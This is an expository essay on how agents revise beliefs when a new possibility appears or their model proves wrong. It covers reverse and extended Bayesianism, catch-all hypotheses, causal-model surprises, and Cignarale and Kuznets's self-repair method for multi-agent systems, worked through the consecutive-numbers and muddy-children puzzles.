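The most common rule was to choose the better-fitting robot. Hardly anyone consistently chose the worse-fitting one, so Aina and Schneider think that most people who used it were trying to choose the better one and made a mistake. People mostly stuck to their method, and 40 per cent used one rule in all seven tasks. The average answer was only about five points from the Bayesian one, but few individuals gave an answer near it.

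Someone who always picks the better-fitting robot starts at 50 per cent for bag A, then rises to 86 if the ball is purple and 56 if it is orange, so either colour makes them more confident of A. No Bayesian can do this, because the average of the possible new probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the old one. The bookmaker who exploited the rigged priors could exploit this person too, by buying a $1 ticket on bag A for 50 cents before the draw and selling it back for at least 56 cents afterwards. Aina and Schneider had 300 pairs of answers in which a participant saw both colours for the same two robots. In half of the pairs, both answers moved in the same direction from 50 per cent.

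Random error does not explain this. In a later study, Aina and Schneider used pairs of robots that agreed on which bag a given colour favoured and differed only in how strongly, and such movements fell from 55 per cent of pairs to 9 per cent. Picking a single model remained common when participants did not know how likely each robot was, and when they had to click repeatedly to see the estimates. It persisted even when a third robot offered the Bayesian answer in one of the tasks. People who scored higher on a test of resisting quick, wrong answers were less likely to pick a single model. The Bayesians' median response time was more than three times that of participants who picked one.

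These results support the last step of Ortoleva's rule, in which the agent adopts one prior and ignores the rest. They do not test the threshold, because participants saw both robots from the start and had no initial favourite that the ball could give them reason to abandon. The experimenters also gave participants every model, so they never had to think of a robot that was not on the screen.

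## A cause nobody had listed: adding a new possibility

A program that diagnoses faults in a factory pump lists three possible causes for a loss of pressure. It gives a leaking seal a probability of 0.5, a blocked filter 0.3 and a faulty motor 0.2. Then a technician adds a fourth possible cause, air getting into the intake pipe. Philosophers and economists call this kind of change, in which an agent gains a possibility it had not considered, awareness growth.

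Conditionalisation cannot add the fourth cause, because the program has no old probability for air in the pipe, not even 0. *Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021) points out that an agent that gives an event probability 0 gives its complement probability 1, whereas an agent that has never considered the event has never considered its complement either. The probabilities of the three listed causes also add up to 1, and conditionalisation would keep that total, so a fourth cause could not get a probability above 0.

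### Keeping the old ratios

The economists Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that the ratios among the old possibilities should stay fixed. If the new cause gets probability x, the agent multiplies the probability of every old cause by 1 − x:

P_new(H) = (1 − x) × P_old(H).

With x = 0.2, the probability for the seal falls to 0.4, for the filter to 0.24 and for the motor to 0.16. If the technician later rules out air in the pipe, conditionalising divides these by 0.8 and restores 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the rule is the reverse of ordinary Bayesian updating.

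Karni and Vierø derive this rule from two conditions on the program's choices. First, if two repair plans would have the same result when air is the cause, the choice between them depends only on the three old causes, so the program should rank them as it did before air was added. Second, its attitude to risk should not change. For an agent that maximises expected utility, these conditions hold exactly when the ratios between the old causes' probabilities stay fixed.

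Their model also covers discoveries that split old possibilities. A state specifies the consequence of every available act, so two acts with two possible consequences give four states. Discovering a third consequence gives nine states, and some probability moves from the original four to the five new ones. Discovering a third act while there are still only two consequences gives eight states, because each of the original four splits in two. The ratio rule then applies to the total probability of each pair.

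An agent can also discover that an act it already knew about can lead to a consequence it already knew about. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the bowls. In the model, the doctors gave this link probability 0. Reverse Bayesianism lets them raise that probability above 0, which conditionalisation cannot do.

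The rule does not determine x, which can matter more than the ratios. Air becomes the most probable cause of the pump's fault once x exceeds one third. Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesian theory does not supply a prior either. That is true, but an ordinary Bayesian needs a prior only once, while this program needs a new value of x at every discovery.

### Discoveries that change the ratios

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson argue that rationality does not always require the ratios between the probabilities of old possibilities to stay fixed, because a new possibility can affect how the old ones compare. In one of their examples, someone sees their partner, who had claimed to be working late, enter their best friend's house, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend suggests that the two might be planning a surprise birthday party. This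 suggestion makes an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship, though the person was already aware of both possibilities.

An example with invented numbers shows where the change comes from. Suppose the prior probability is 0.1 for an affair and 0.9 for a friendship. The visit and the false excuse have probability 0.5 given an affair and 0.01 given a friendship, so they raise the probability of an affair to 0.85. Now split friendship into two cases, with and without a party. Suppose a party has a one in ten chance given a friendship, and that it also gives the visit and excuse a probability of 0.5. The prior times the likelihood then rises from 0.009 to about 0.053 for friendship and stays at 0.05 for an affair, so the probability of an affair drops to about 0.48.

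The priors of 0.1 and 0.9 did not change in this calculation, so a defender of reverse Bayesianism can apply it to the agent's beliefs before the evidence, then have the agent use the evidence again. Steele and Stefánsson consider a similar two-step reply and reject it because the second step looks like a spontaneous change of mind. But in the party case the agent has a good reason for the second step. It calculated the old likelihoods without an explanation it now recognises, just as the Uranus agent did before it supposed another planet.

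Steele and Stefánsson's cinema example divides the old possibilities more finely without adding any outside them. A filmgoer wonders whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy, then realises that the difficulty of its language will matter too. The filmgoer thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded and would choose a film in easy language, and associates easy language with thrillers, so becomes more confident that the film is a thriller. Steele and Stefánsson argue that the filmgoer could not have drawn this conclusion earlier, because language difficulty was the missing link in the inference. The two-step reply may also work here, with what the filmgoer knows about the owner as the old evidence. But it requires a prior from before the agent knew anything relevant, and few agents keep one.

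### The same numbers, two right answers

*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) presents a harder problem, using two cases. In the first, a guest staying at Bob's flat hears singing in the shower. Bob is a tenant and his landlord lives there too, so the guest gives each of them a probability of 0.5 of being the singer. The guest then realises that there could be another tenant. In the second, someone about to toss a fair ten-pence coin believes that the tails side always shows a lion, then learns that some coins show Stonehenge instead.

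Reverse Bayesianism fails in both cases if it applies to every pair of old propositions. "The singer is a tenant" and "the singer is Bob" both had probability 0.5, so they must stay equal. The other tenant must then get probability 0, which conditionalisation cannot raise later.

The sensible answers differ, as the table shows with an illustrative 0.2 for the new possibility.

| | Landlord, or heads | Bob, or lion | Other tenant, or Stonehenge |
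|---|---|---|---|
| Before, in both cases | 0.5 | 0.5 | not listed |
| Singer, after | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Coin, after | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Adding the other tenant lowers the probability of both Bob and the landlord, whereas adding Stonehenge lowers only the lion's, since a new design on the tails side does not make tails more likely. Yet the two cases have the same logical structure and starting numbers, so Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on reverse Bayesianism will give the right answer in both. Steele and Stefánsson had suggested elsewhere that the ratio of two propositions' probabilities should stay fixed when the discovery is irrelevant to the comparison between them. By their definition, Stonehenge is irrelevant to the comparison between heads and the lion because it is incompatible with both, so their restriction would wrongly make tails more likely than heads.

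If air in the pipe is a separate kind of fault, the pump program should take the probability for it from all three old causes. But suppose the program had assumed that seals leak only through wear, and then learns that a cleaning chemical can also damage them. If it gives this new cause 0.2, all of that should come from the seal's 0.5. This leaves 0.3 for wear and doesn't change the probabilities of the filter and motor.

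Mahtani's explanation is that people have attitudes to possibilities they have never consciously considered. A guest visiting what looks like shared accommodation for the first time would be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant, while a close friend who had often stayed in a small, homely flat would be astonished to meet one there. If these dispositions to be surprised count as probabilities, the guest can conditionalise after all. This may describe people well, but a program has such dispositions only if its designer or training put them there.

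Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, defends a version of reverse Bayesianism that divides the change into two stages. The agent first decides which propositions on the new list match propositions on the old one, and only then extends its probabilities. It could carry over "tails" in the coin case and "Bob" in the singer case, and the ratio rule would give the sensible answer in both. Roussos recommends disturbing earlier reasoning as little as possible when matching propositions, but leaves open how agents choose the match. The result therefore depends mostly on that choice, which requires knowing something about coins and flats.

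### Extending the list, then conditioning

An agent that discovers a new possibility often receives other information at the same time. In Piermont's example, a patient has one of three diseases, A with probability 1/2, B with 1/4 and C with 1/4. The doctor calls to say that C has two variants, C1 and C2, and that the patient's tests rule out C2. The patient had never heard of the variants, so they had assigned no probability to "not C2" and cannot conditionalise on it.

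Piermont's rule, extended Bayesianism, has two steps:

1. The agent extends its old probabilities to the longer list without changing any of the old totals. The patient might split C evenly, giving each variant 1/8.
2. The agent conditionalises on what it has learned. Removing C2 leaves a total of 7/8, so A rises to 4/7, B to 2/7, and C falls to 1/7.

A remains twice as probable as B because the news is not evidence against either. The patient could have split C differently, and A's final probability could be anywhere between 1/2 and 2/3 depending on the share given to C2, so the rule gives a range rather than a single answer. If the doctor had described the variants without ruling one out, only the first step would apply, and the result would be the same as under reverse Bayesianism. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) have also generalised reverse Bayesianism to discoveries that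 eliminate some old possibilities.

Extended Bayesianism constrains beliefs very little when the new information divides every possibility on the old list. Suppose the filmgoer gives thrillers and comedies a probability of 0.5 each and then learns that the film's language is easy. If 80 per cent of thrillers and 40 per cent of comedies have easy language, the probability of a thriller rises to 0.67. If the percentages are reversed, it falls to 0.33. The old beliefs contain nothing about language, so Piermont's rule allows any result that does not raise an old probability from 0, and it cannot predict the filmgoer's change of mind. Piermont regards this freedom as appropriate because such a discovery changes how the agent sees every old possibility.

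Piermont proves that a single probability distribution over the final list of possibilities could have produced the agent's beliefs at every stage in a series of discoveries, provided each step follows the rule and the agent never learns anything its old beliefs had ruled out. The agent therefore behaves like a Bayesian who had the full list all along but could not yet tell some of the possibilities apart.

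### A place for "something else"

An agent could reserve some probability for unlisted causes from the start. Suppose the pump program had given the seal 0.45, the filter 0.27, the motor 0.18 and "something else" 0.1. When the program is told that air in the pipe is a possible cause, it can divide the 0.1, perhaps giving 0.06 to air and keeping 0.04 for causes still unknown. The other probabilities do not change, and conditionalisation works throughout. Philosophers call the "something else" entry a catch-all hypothesis.

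It is hard to work out what a catch-all predicts. Suppose the pump makes an unusual noise, which each of the three known causes would produce with probability 0.01. If "something else" would produce it with probability 0.5, the noise raises the probability of the catch-all from 0.1 to about 0.85. If that figure is 0.01, the probability stays at 0.1. Nobody can calculate the figure, because "something else" doesn't specify a cause. Astronomers before Einstein had the same problem with the hypothesis "Newton's law fails". For this reason, the philosopher Wesley Salmon wrote of the "utter intractability" of the catch-all.

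de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, replies that not knowing what a hypothesis says is different from knowing nothing about it. Someone who receives a wrapped book from a lover of experimental literature may have good reason to think it is neither a novel nor a collection of poems, without being able to name another genre. A physicist who knows how many past theories failed can reasonably expect today's to fail too. Listed hypotheses can be just as hard to judge. A person with no training in physics may have no idea how probable supersymmetry is, but nobody concludes that it has no place in a Bayesian model.

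Steele and Stefánsson accept that an agent may have a catch-all but doubt that rationality requires one. They argue that the agent would need some grasp of the full set of possibilities to define "none of the above", and it lacks that grasp. Mahtani's cases raise a further practical problem, which is where to put the catch-all. A single "something else" at the end of the list is not enough, because "some other singer" and "some other design on the tails side" take probability from different entries.

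Past experience can sometimes supply the number. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, examines rules that statisticians and biologists developed for problems such as predicting whether the next animal caught will belong to a new species. Suppose the program has seen n faults with k different causes, and n_j of the faults had cause j. For the next fault,

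P(a new cause) = (α × k + θ) / (n + θ),

P(cause j) = (n_j − α) / (n + θ).

The parameter θ sets the initial expectation of a new cause, and α sets how much each new cause found raises the expectation of another. With α = 0 and θ = 1, the rule is the one Augustus De Morgan published in 1838. After ten faults, five from seals, three from filters and two from motors, the probability that the next fault has a new cause is 1/11, or about 0.09. Raising α to 0.5 increases this probability to about 0.23.

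If the eleventh fault turns out to come from air in the pipe, De Morgan's rule gives the four known causes probabilities of 5/12, 3/12, 2/12 and 1/12 for the next fault, and leaves 1/12 for a cause not yet seen. The three original causes keep their ratios of 5 to 3 to 2, and Schipper shows that the general formula also satisfies reverse Bayesianism. These rules fill the gap that Karni and Vierø left, but only for repeated events that arise in much the same way. They also assume that the program discovers a cause by observing a case of it, so they don't cover the technician's remark, which isn't itself a fault.

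An agent choosing what to do must also judge how good or bad the unknown outcome would be. Karni and Vierø (2016) extend their theory to an agent that expects to make discoveries. This agent assigns a probability to finding an unknown consequence and a utility to consequences it cannot describe.

### What people do

In *Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2024) tested reverse Bayesianism experimentally. When an unforeseen change produced a new situation that still contained elements of the old one, participants did not systematically depart from the rule. When a change of regime was possible, they eventually replaced their model of the old situation with a completely different one.

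The first result concerns systematic departures, so individual participants may still have strayed from the fixed ratios in both directions. The second suggests that people keep the old ratios only while they think the old model still applies. The word "eventually" suggests that people did not discard their model at the first surprise.

Schipper (2025) proposes a rule that allows both reactions. The agent chooses among weighted priors, as in Ortoleva's theory. When it becomes aware of something new, it applies reverse Bayesianism to every prior and to the weights, then picks the prior that now has the largest weight. This preserves the old ratios if the agent keeps the same prior, but if it switches to another, an observer who sees only its current beliefs will think it has violated reverse Bayesianism.

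### Data that no current model explains

An agent may first notice a gap in its list when one of its own actions has an unexpected result. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies an agent that is unsure which causal model of the world is true. A causal model here is a set of equations that determine some variables from others. The agent intervenes on a variable, observes the result, and discards every model that could not have produced it. If any of the models it believes in remain, it conditionalises. If none do, it turns to the fallback beliefs in its conditional probability system.

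The main example is a story about a governor in colonial India who offers a bounty for dead cobras. In the governor's model, a bounty makes people hunt snakes, which reduces the snake population from 1 to 0. The total cost of the snakes and the bounty is then 1, compared with 2 if the governor does nothing. But people start breeding cobras to collect the money, and some escape. The population rises to 2 and the cost to 5. This outcome had probability 0 in the governor's model, so the governor switches to a model that includes breeding and withdraws the bounty.

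Halpern and colleagues put the new model in the conditional probability system themselves. They say this system describes how the agent will react, rather than beliefs it consciously holds. The designer of an artificial agent would have to supply the breeding model, or a procedure for generating it, in advance.

An agent can have a false model and never be surprised. Halpern and colleagues imagine a tribe whose members perform a ritual before dawn every day because they believe the sun would not rise without it. Skipping the ritual once would prove them wrong, but they expect that skipping it would be a disaster, so they never try. The sun rises every morning, as their model predicts. Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state, in which the best action according to the agent's beliefs produces no evidence that would change those beliefs. They prove that if nothing in the environment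 is random and the agent's conditional probability system includes the true model, the agent always ends up in a steady state, though its beliefs may still be false.

When outcomes are random, the agent may never settle on one action. Suppose it can press a left or a right button, and it considers two models. In one, the right button pays off 75 per cent of the time and the left 50 per cent. In the other, the figures are reversed. In fact, both buttons pay off half the time. If the agent keeps pressing the right button, it sees it pay off about half the time, which favours the model in which the left is better, so it switches. The left button also pays off half the time, so the agent eventually switches back, and the cycle repeats forever. Both models allow a success or a failure on any press, so no observation has probability 0 and the agent never consults its fallback beliefs.

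Halpern and colleagues also describe an agent that suspects its list is incomplete. It estimates the chance s that an action will reveal something it cannot currently explain, and puts a value v on such a discovery. The value of the action is then

s × v + (1 − s) × (its value according to the current models).

This gives the agent a reason to experiment, but the reason is weakest where its current models predict a good result. The tribe's members think the ritual works very well, so they would risk a morning without it only if s or v were high.

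## Two puzzles with a false shared assumption: agents that rebuild their model

An agent that works with others needs assumptions about them as well as the world. It may assume that they define their terms as it does, follow the same rules and started from the same list of possibilities. If one of these assumptions is false, a truthful remark from another agent can contradict everything the first agent believes.

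*A priori Belief Updates as a Method for Agent Self-Recovery* (Cignarale and Kuznets, 2023) proposes a way for such an agent to recover while running, without a designer restarting it. The method is meant for self-adaptive and self-organising systems, in which each machine carries a description of the system it belongs to and can change some of the assumptions its designer gave it. The paper develops the method on two logic puzzles small enough to work through by hand.

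### A disagreement about zero

Ada and Ben each privately receive a natural number, and both hear that the two numbers are consecutive. Ada has 1 and Ben has 2. They may say whether they know each other's number, but not what their own number is.

If both count 0 as a natural number, they need four remarks to solve the puzzle. Ada says she doesn't know Ben's number, since he could have 0 or 2. Ben says he doesn't know hers either, since she could have 1 or 3. Ada can now rule out 0, because with 0 Ben would have known she had 1, so she says she knows his number. If she had 3, she would still be unsure whether he had 2 or 4, so Ben now knows she has 1.

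Now suppose Ada learned at school that the natural numbers start at 1, while Ben learned that they start at 0. Neither suspects that the other learned something different. Ada rules out 0 and says at once that she knows Ben's number, and Ben can't see how she could.

A Kripke model makes the difficulty exact. Each possible world is a pair of numbers, with Ada's first. A link with an agent's name on it joins two worlds that the agent cannot tell apart. Ben believes that he and Ada share this model:

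(1,0) —Ada— (1,2) —Ben— (3,2) —Ada— (3,4) —Ben— …

Ada believes that they share a shorter one:

(1,2) —Ben— (3,2) —Ada— (3,4) —Ben— …

Ben knows his own number, so he thinks only (1,2) and (3,2) could be the real situation. He needs the other worlds to work out what Ada might be thinking. For instance, if she has 1, she cannot rule out (1,0).

Puzzle analyses usually assume that all the agents know the same model and know that they share it. Cignarale and Kuznets drop this assumption and give each agent its own part of a larger model. They also place the real world outside both lines, so no agent's list is guaranteed to contain it, although a list may contain an exact copy.

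In this kind of logic, a public announcement deletes every world in which the announced statement is false. Ada announces that she knows Ben has 2. (Naming the number keeps the formula short and doesn't affect the reasoning.) In Ben's line, Ada cannot tell whether Ben has 0 or 2 at (1,0) and (1,2), whether he has 2 or 4 at (3,2) and (3,4), and so on without end. The announcement is false in all of these worlds, so it deletes the whole line. In Ada's line, the announcement is true at (1,2), so that world remains.

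Ben now has no possible worlds. An agent believes a statement if it is true in every world the agent considers possible, so an agent with no possible worlds believes every statement. Ben therefore believes both that Ada has 1 and that she doesn't. A machine in this state cannot act properly. If it is instructed to open a valve when the pressure is high and close it otherwise, it would have to do both.

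An agent in Ben's position often concludes that it or the other agent is faulty, as did the machine that received a late message. Engineers call an agent byzantine if its faults may take any form, including false memories and perceptions. If Ben thought Ada was byzantine, he would ignore her remark and never solve the puzzle.

### Ben's repair, step by step

Cignarale and Kuznets have Ben build a replacement from four parts.

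1. The trial model is Ben's new guess at how things stand. Ada's remark was about her own beliefs and not directly about the numbers, so he sees no reason to change the pairs. He reuses his old line, starting at (1,0).
2. From the trial model, Ben picks the worlds he now holds possible. These are (1,2) and (3,2), the ones in which he has 2.
3. The backup model describes how the other agents see things. Ben guesses that Ada counts from 1, so this line starts at (1,2).
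4. The correspondence matches worlds in the trial model with worlds in the backup model. Ben matches each pair of numbers with the same pair, which leaves (1,0) without a partner.

The correspondence must meet three coherence conditions:

- Atomic coherence: matched worlds agree on every basic fact, which here means the two numbers.
- Reasoning coherence: another agent can tell two matched trial worlds apart exactly when it can tell their partners apart.
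- Simulation coherence: if another agent at a matched backup world considers some further backup world possible, that further world must have a partner in the trial model, and the agent must consider the partner possible from the matching trial world.

Under simulation coherence, Ben cannot credit Ada with a possibility missing from his own picture of her situation. He can still think that she overlooks something, as she overlooks (1,0). Cignarale and Kuznets compare him to the designer of a distributed system, whose model of the system covers more than the machines' own models.

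Ben then combines the two worlds he holds possible with the whole backup model, and uses the rest of the trial model only to work out Ada's links. In the trial model, Ada is unsure at (3,2) whether the world is (3,2) or (3,4). Both worlds have partners in the backup model, so Ben links (3,2) to those partners. At (1,2), she is unsure whether the world is (1,0) or (1,2), but only (1,2) has a partner. Ben now believes that Ada is certain of his number if she has 1, and uncertain if she has 3.

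Finally, Ben replays the announcement in his own part of the model. It is false at (3,2) and true at (1,2), so he concludes that Ada has 1. Like the Uranus agent, he changed a premise first and then reapplied the old evidence. He still counts 0 as a natural number, but he has given up the premise that Ada does too.

The method can also show Ben that Ada is wrong. Suppose he had 0 instead of 2. Ada would still say she knew his number, and this would still baffle Ben, who would expect her to hesitate between 0 and 2. After the same repair, he considers only the world (1,0) possible. In the trial model, Ada confuses this world with (1,2), and only (1,2) has a partner, so Ben concludes that she wrongly believes he has 2.

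### What the method guarantees

Cignarale and Kuznets prove that after such a repair the agent's beliefs no longer contradict each other. The repair doesn't change any facts about the real world or any other agent's beliefs. It also preserves introspection, so agents remain aware of what they believe and what they don't.

The agent's new beliefs are consistent by definition, because the agent must hold at least one new world possible. But they stay consistent after the replay if the announcement is true in at least one of those worlds. If Ben had guessed that Ada counts negative numbers too, she would still hesitate between 0 and 2 at (1,2), and the replay would again leave him with no possible worlds. He would have to reject that repair and try another.

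A repair can also pass the test without being right. Suppose Ben decides that Ada peeked at his number. In his new trial and backup models, she can tell all the worlds apart. Her announcement is true at both (1,2) and (3,2), so his beliefs are consistent, but he still doesn't know whether she has 1 or 3. This repair explains her remark as well as the repair about zero does, and the three conditions don't favour either.

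The quality of the repaired beliefs depends entirely on the guesses. Cignarale and Kuznets show that the agent's beliefs about facts come from the worlds it picked in the trial model, and its beliefs about what the others think about one another come only from the backup model. Some properties of the two models can disappear when the agent combines them. For example, everyone's beliefs may be true in both models but false in the combination, because the agent now attributes to the others a picture that it has rejected.

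### Three children and one muddy face

The second puzzle involves children who have been playing in the mud. Each can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them has a muddy forehead, then repeatedly asks any child who knows whether their own is muddy to step forward. If exactly one child is muddy, that child sees only clean foreheads and steps forward at once. If two are muddy, each of those two sees one muddy forehead and waits. When nobody steps forward, each realises that the other must have seen mud too, so both step forward the second time. In general, if *k* children are muddy, they all step forward the *k*th time he asks.

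In the variant that Cignarale and Kuznets study, Ada, Ben and Cleo have played so often that they all assume at least two of them will be muddy, but today only Ada is. Each child may be muddy or clean, which gives eight possible worlds. The assumption leaves only the four in which Ada and Ben, Ada and Cleo, Ben and Cleo, or all three are muddy.

Ada sees two clean faces, which fits none of the four worlds, so her beliefs become contradictory before anyone speaks. Ben sees that Ada is muddy and Cleo is clean, so he concludes that he must be the second muddy child. Cleo reasons the same way about herself. All three rely on the same false assumption, but only Ada has evidence against it.

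For her trial model, Ada weakens the assumption to "at least one of us is muddy", which allows seven worlds. Only the world in which she alone is muddy fits what she sees. She keeps the four worlds for the backup model because she has no reason to think Ben and Cleo have changed their minds. After the repair, she correctly believes that she is the only muddy child, that Ben thinks he and Ada are muddy, and that Cleo thinks she and Ada are muddy.

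When the father asks, all three step forward. Ada expected this, but Ben did not. He thought Cleo could see two muddy faces, his and Ada's, and so could not tell whether she was muddy herself. Ben surprised Cleo for the same reason. Ben and Cleo each now have contradictory beliefs and have to repair them.

Suppose Ben and Cleo copy Ada's method. Ben's trial model contains two worlds that fit what he sees, one in which only Ada is muddy and one in which he is muddy too. He then replays what happened. If he were muddy, Cleo would have seen two muddy faces and stayed where she was, so he drops that world and concludes that only Ada is muddy. Cleo reaches the same conclusion.

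Every child now has the right answer, but each also holds the outdated belief that the other two have contradictory beliefs. Ben's and Cleo's beliefs were contradictory just after everyone stepped forward, and Ada's were at the start. Each child then made a repair that the others couldn't see, and the method doesn't require an agent to guess how another will repair its beliefs. Cignarale and Kuznets defend this limit by arguing that such repairs are partly guesswork, so one agent has little reason to expect to reproduce another's.

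### A mistake that everyone confirms

Suppose that all three children are clean. Each sees two clean faces, so all three have contradictory beliefs from the start. If each weakens the assumption to "at least one of us is muddy", each concludes that they are the only muddy child. Each also keeps the old four worlds as the backup model, so each believes that the other two wrongly think that they themselves are muddy too.

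When the father asks, all three step forward, each acting on a false belief. Each of them expected this, so the result seems to confirm their beliefs and nobody has any reason to re-examine them.

Stepping forward also makes each child believe that the other two are now confused, as Ben and Cleo were in the previous case, so the children can't correct one another. If Ada believes that Ben's beliefs are contradictory, then in every world she considers possible, Ben believes every statement. Hearing that he believes she is clean rules out none of those worlds, so she learns nothing about her own face.

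Cignarale and Kuznets conclude that no later communication can correct the error. That holds for anything the children report about their own beliefs, but it seems too strong as a general claim. The model treats the father as an outside announcer whose statements are true. If he said that nobody was muddy, his announcement would eliminate the only world each child considers possible and force another repair.

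A more cautious repair would have exposed the mistake. If each child had dropped the assumption altogether and used all eight worlds as the trial model, Ada would have considered it possible that she was muddy and possible that nobody was, so she would have stayed where she was. Ben and Cleo would have done the same. But each child would still have expected the other two to step forward, because in the backup model those two think they are muddy. When nobody moved, all three would have seen that their beliefs were wrong and had a second chance to correct them. The bolder repair gave each child a definite answer sooner but hid the error.

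### Searching for a repair

Cignarale and Kuznets offer no algorithm that picks the right repair. They cite the Duhem–Quine problem, which is that an agent can't tell from a contradiction which assumption caused it. They suggest that the less an agent trusts its old beliefs, the fewer restrictions it should place on the trial model. Ben should keep the laws of arithmetic, for example, but if he thinks someone misheard the rules, he might include pairs of numbers that aren't consecutive.

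They also describe several heuristics that a program could run as a trial-and-error search through a finite list. One is to keep a few complete models in stock and try them in different combinations, one for the agent and one for the others. With two definitions of the natural numbers, Ben has four combinations:

| Ben counts from | Ben thinks Ada counts from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | contradiction (the model that failed) |
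| 0 | 1 | Ada has 1 |
| 1 | 1 | Ada has 1 |
| 1 | 0 | fails simulation coherence |

In the last row, Ada would consider (1,0) possible although Ben's trial model doesn't contain it. The second and third rows give the same answer about Ada's number, but they differ on whether Ben gives up his own definition or only his belief about hers. To decide between them, Ben would need evidence from outside the search, such as a textbook.

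Another heuristic is to keep the main model and vary the extra assumptions imposed on it. The children did this when they moved from "at least two" to "at least one", and they could have dropped the assumption entirely if that had failed. The agent can also use an earlier failure to narrow the next assumption. For example, after rejecting "at least two", it can try "at least one, but not at least two", which means exactly one. If a factual announcement caused the problem, the agent can consider only repairs in which the announced statement is true in at least one world it considers possible. The most drastic option is to change the logic, for instance by supposing that the others are not fully aware of their own beliefs.

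Varying assumptions in this way is easiest when the agent can write them down. Cignarale and Kuznets call an assumption explicit if a single formula expresses it, as with "at least two of us are muddy". Other assumptions, such as "everybody's beliefs are true", are implicit in the structure of the model and would need a separate formula for every agent and every statement. Cignarale and Kuznets give no list of axioms for these repairs because there are uncountably many possible models but only countably many formulas, so most models have no formula that describes them.

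A search that stops at the first consistent result can stop at a false one, as happened to the clean children. "At least one" came before "no assumption" on their list, and it was consistent but false. If they had checked the rest of the list, they would also have found the true world, but they would still have needed a way to choose between the two results.

An agent could instead store its fallback beliefs in advance, ranked by plausibility, as the governor in the cobra story did. Cignarale and Kuznets reject this for self-adaptive systems. The initial model would have to contain every repair the agent might consider, which would make it much larger. The designer would also have chosen the repairs and their order, so the agent would be carrying out instructions instead of rethinking its assumptions. They accept that storing fallback beliefs may suit traditional systems.

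The contrast is less sharp than it seems, because a stock of complete models is also a set of stored fallbacks. The method allows a trial model that nobody prepared, but it doesn't include an account of where such a model would come from. *On A priori Belief Updates in the Epistemic Analysis of Distributed Systems* (Cignarale, 2025) places that question outside the theory and compares finding the laws of such reasoning to discovering how Einstein came up with relativity.

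### Repair by the designer

Cignarale's dissertation compares this method with one in which the system's designer changes what the agents believe. The input to the designer's method is a goal that states what certain agents should believe afterwards. In Cignarale's example, two machines, A and B, are undecided about a statement p, and the system is in danger if both come to believe it. An error makes B believe p. The designer wants A to believe that p is false and that B believes p, so that A will be less inclined to trust B if B reports p. B should not notice the change to A.

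The procedure builds the new model in layers. The top layer is the real world, which no agent considers possible. Three groups of worlds below it represent what B believes, what A believes, and what A believes about B's beliefs. The bottom layer is a copy of the old model, which supplies every belief that the goal doesn't mention. For instance, B's beliefs about A come from this copy, so B still thinks that A is undecided.

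Cignarale proves that the goal is always true after the update and that statements independent of it keep their truth values. If the goal changes only what someone else thinks an agent believes, that agent keeps all its own beliefs. Repeating the update has no further effect, which is an advantage over the standard technique. In one example, the standard technique turns a model with *N* worlds into one with 2*N* − 1 each time an agent receives the same private message, so two worlds become three, then five, then nine, while Cignarale's version stays at three.

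However, this method can only add beliefs. The goal cannot require an agent to become unsure of something, because new doubts could contradict what the agent already believes. It also cannot require that either A or B believe a statement without specifying which, because there would be more than one way to meet the goal.

The method also works by filtering worlds the agent already considers possible. If the designer wants an agent to believe a fact it has ruled out, the filter removes all the agent's worlds and its beliefs become contradictory. Once B is certain of p, the designer cannot use this method to convince B that p is false. The father could not use it to convince Ben that he is clean either, because Ben is certain that he is muddy. An agent that repairs itself creates new worlds, so it can recover from this kind of error.

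| | Repair by the designer | Repair by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| What prompts it | unwanted behaviour that the designer notices | a contradiction in the agent's own beliefs |
| What it starts from | a goal stating the beliefs to add | a trial model and a backup model, partly guessed |
| Source of the new beliefs | worlds the agent already considers possible | new worlds |
| Can it rescue an agent with no possible worlds? | no | yes |
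| What it leaves alone | everything independent of the goal | the facts and every other agent's beliefs |

A designer can also redesign the system and restart it with new assumptions, which allows more changes than this method does. Cignarale and Kuznets argue that this becomes too expensive as systems grow, because the behaviour of larger systems is harder to predict and monitor. The muddy children puzzle suggests another reason to let agents repair themselves. When only Ada is muddy, she discovers the false assumption before the others. Replacing everybody's model at that moment would change Ben's and Cleo's beliefs before they had any reason to change them.

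In both methods, the new assumption comes from outside the logic, either from the designer's reasoning or from the agent's search. Cignarale also assumes a single designer, although real systems usually have a team whose members may disagree.

### Recovering trust between agents

After their repairs, the muddy children dismiss one another as hopelessly confused, which is close to treating one another as byzantine. In a fault-tolerant network, working machines can manage without information from byzantine ones, but for most tasks the working machines must greatly outnumber the byzantine ones. Each of the three children has dismissed the other two, and so has nobody left to learn from.

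Cignarale develops a less drastic option for systems whose members follow different rules. The receiver sorts possible senders into types and translates a message differently for each type. If *s* sends the message φ, the receiver learns, for every type T,

if *s* is of type T, then *s* knows the T-translation of φ.

Cignarale calls this operator creed and tests it on a puzzle by Raymond Smullyan, set on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. One of two islanders says, "At least one of us is a knave." Creed translates a knight's statement as the statement itself and a knave's as its opposite. If the speaker were a knave, they would know that neither islander was a knave, which is impossible. The speaker is therefore a knight, the statement is true, and the other islander is a knave. The receiver learns both islanders' types from one message without knowing beforehand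 whether to trust it.

The same approach suits a bank's network of cash machines during a software update. The bank can't update every machine at once, so for a while old and new programs exchange messages. The new program can include a translation for messages from the old one, much as Ben reinterpreted Ada's remark in the first puzzle using her definition of a natural number. The old program has no translation for new messages, so it can detect only that the sender doesn't follow the old rules. This does little harm as long as the bank updates only a few machines at a time, and the problem disappears once the receiver is updated too.

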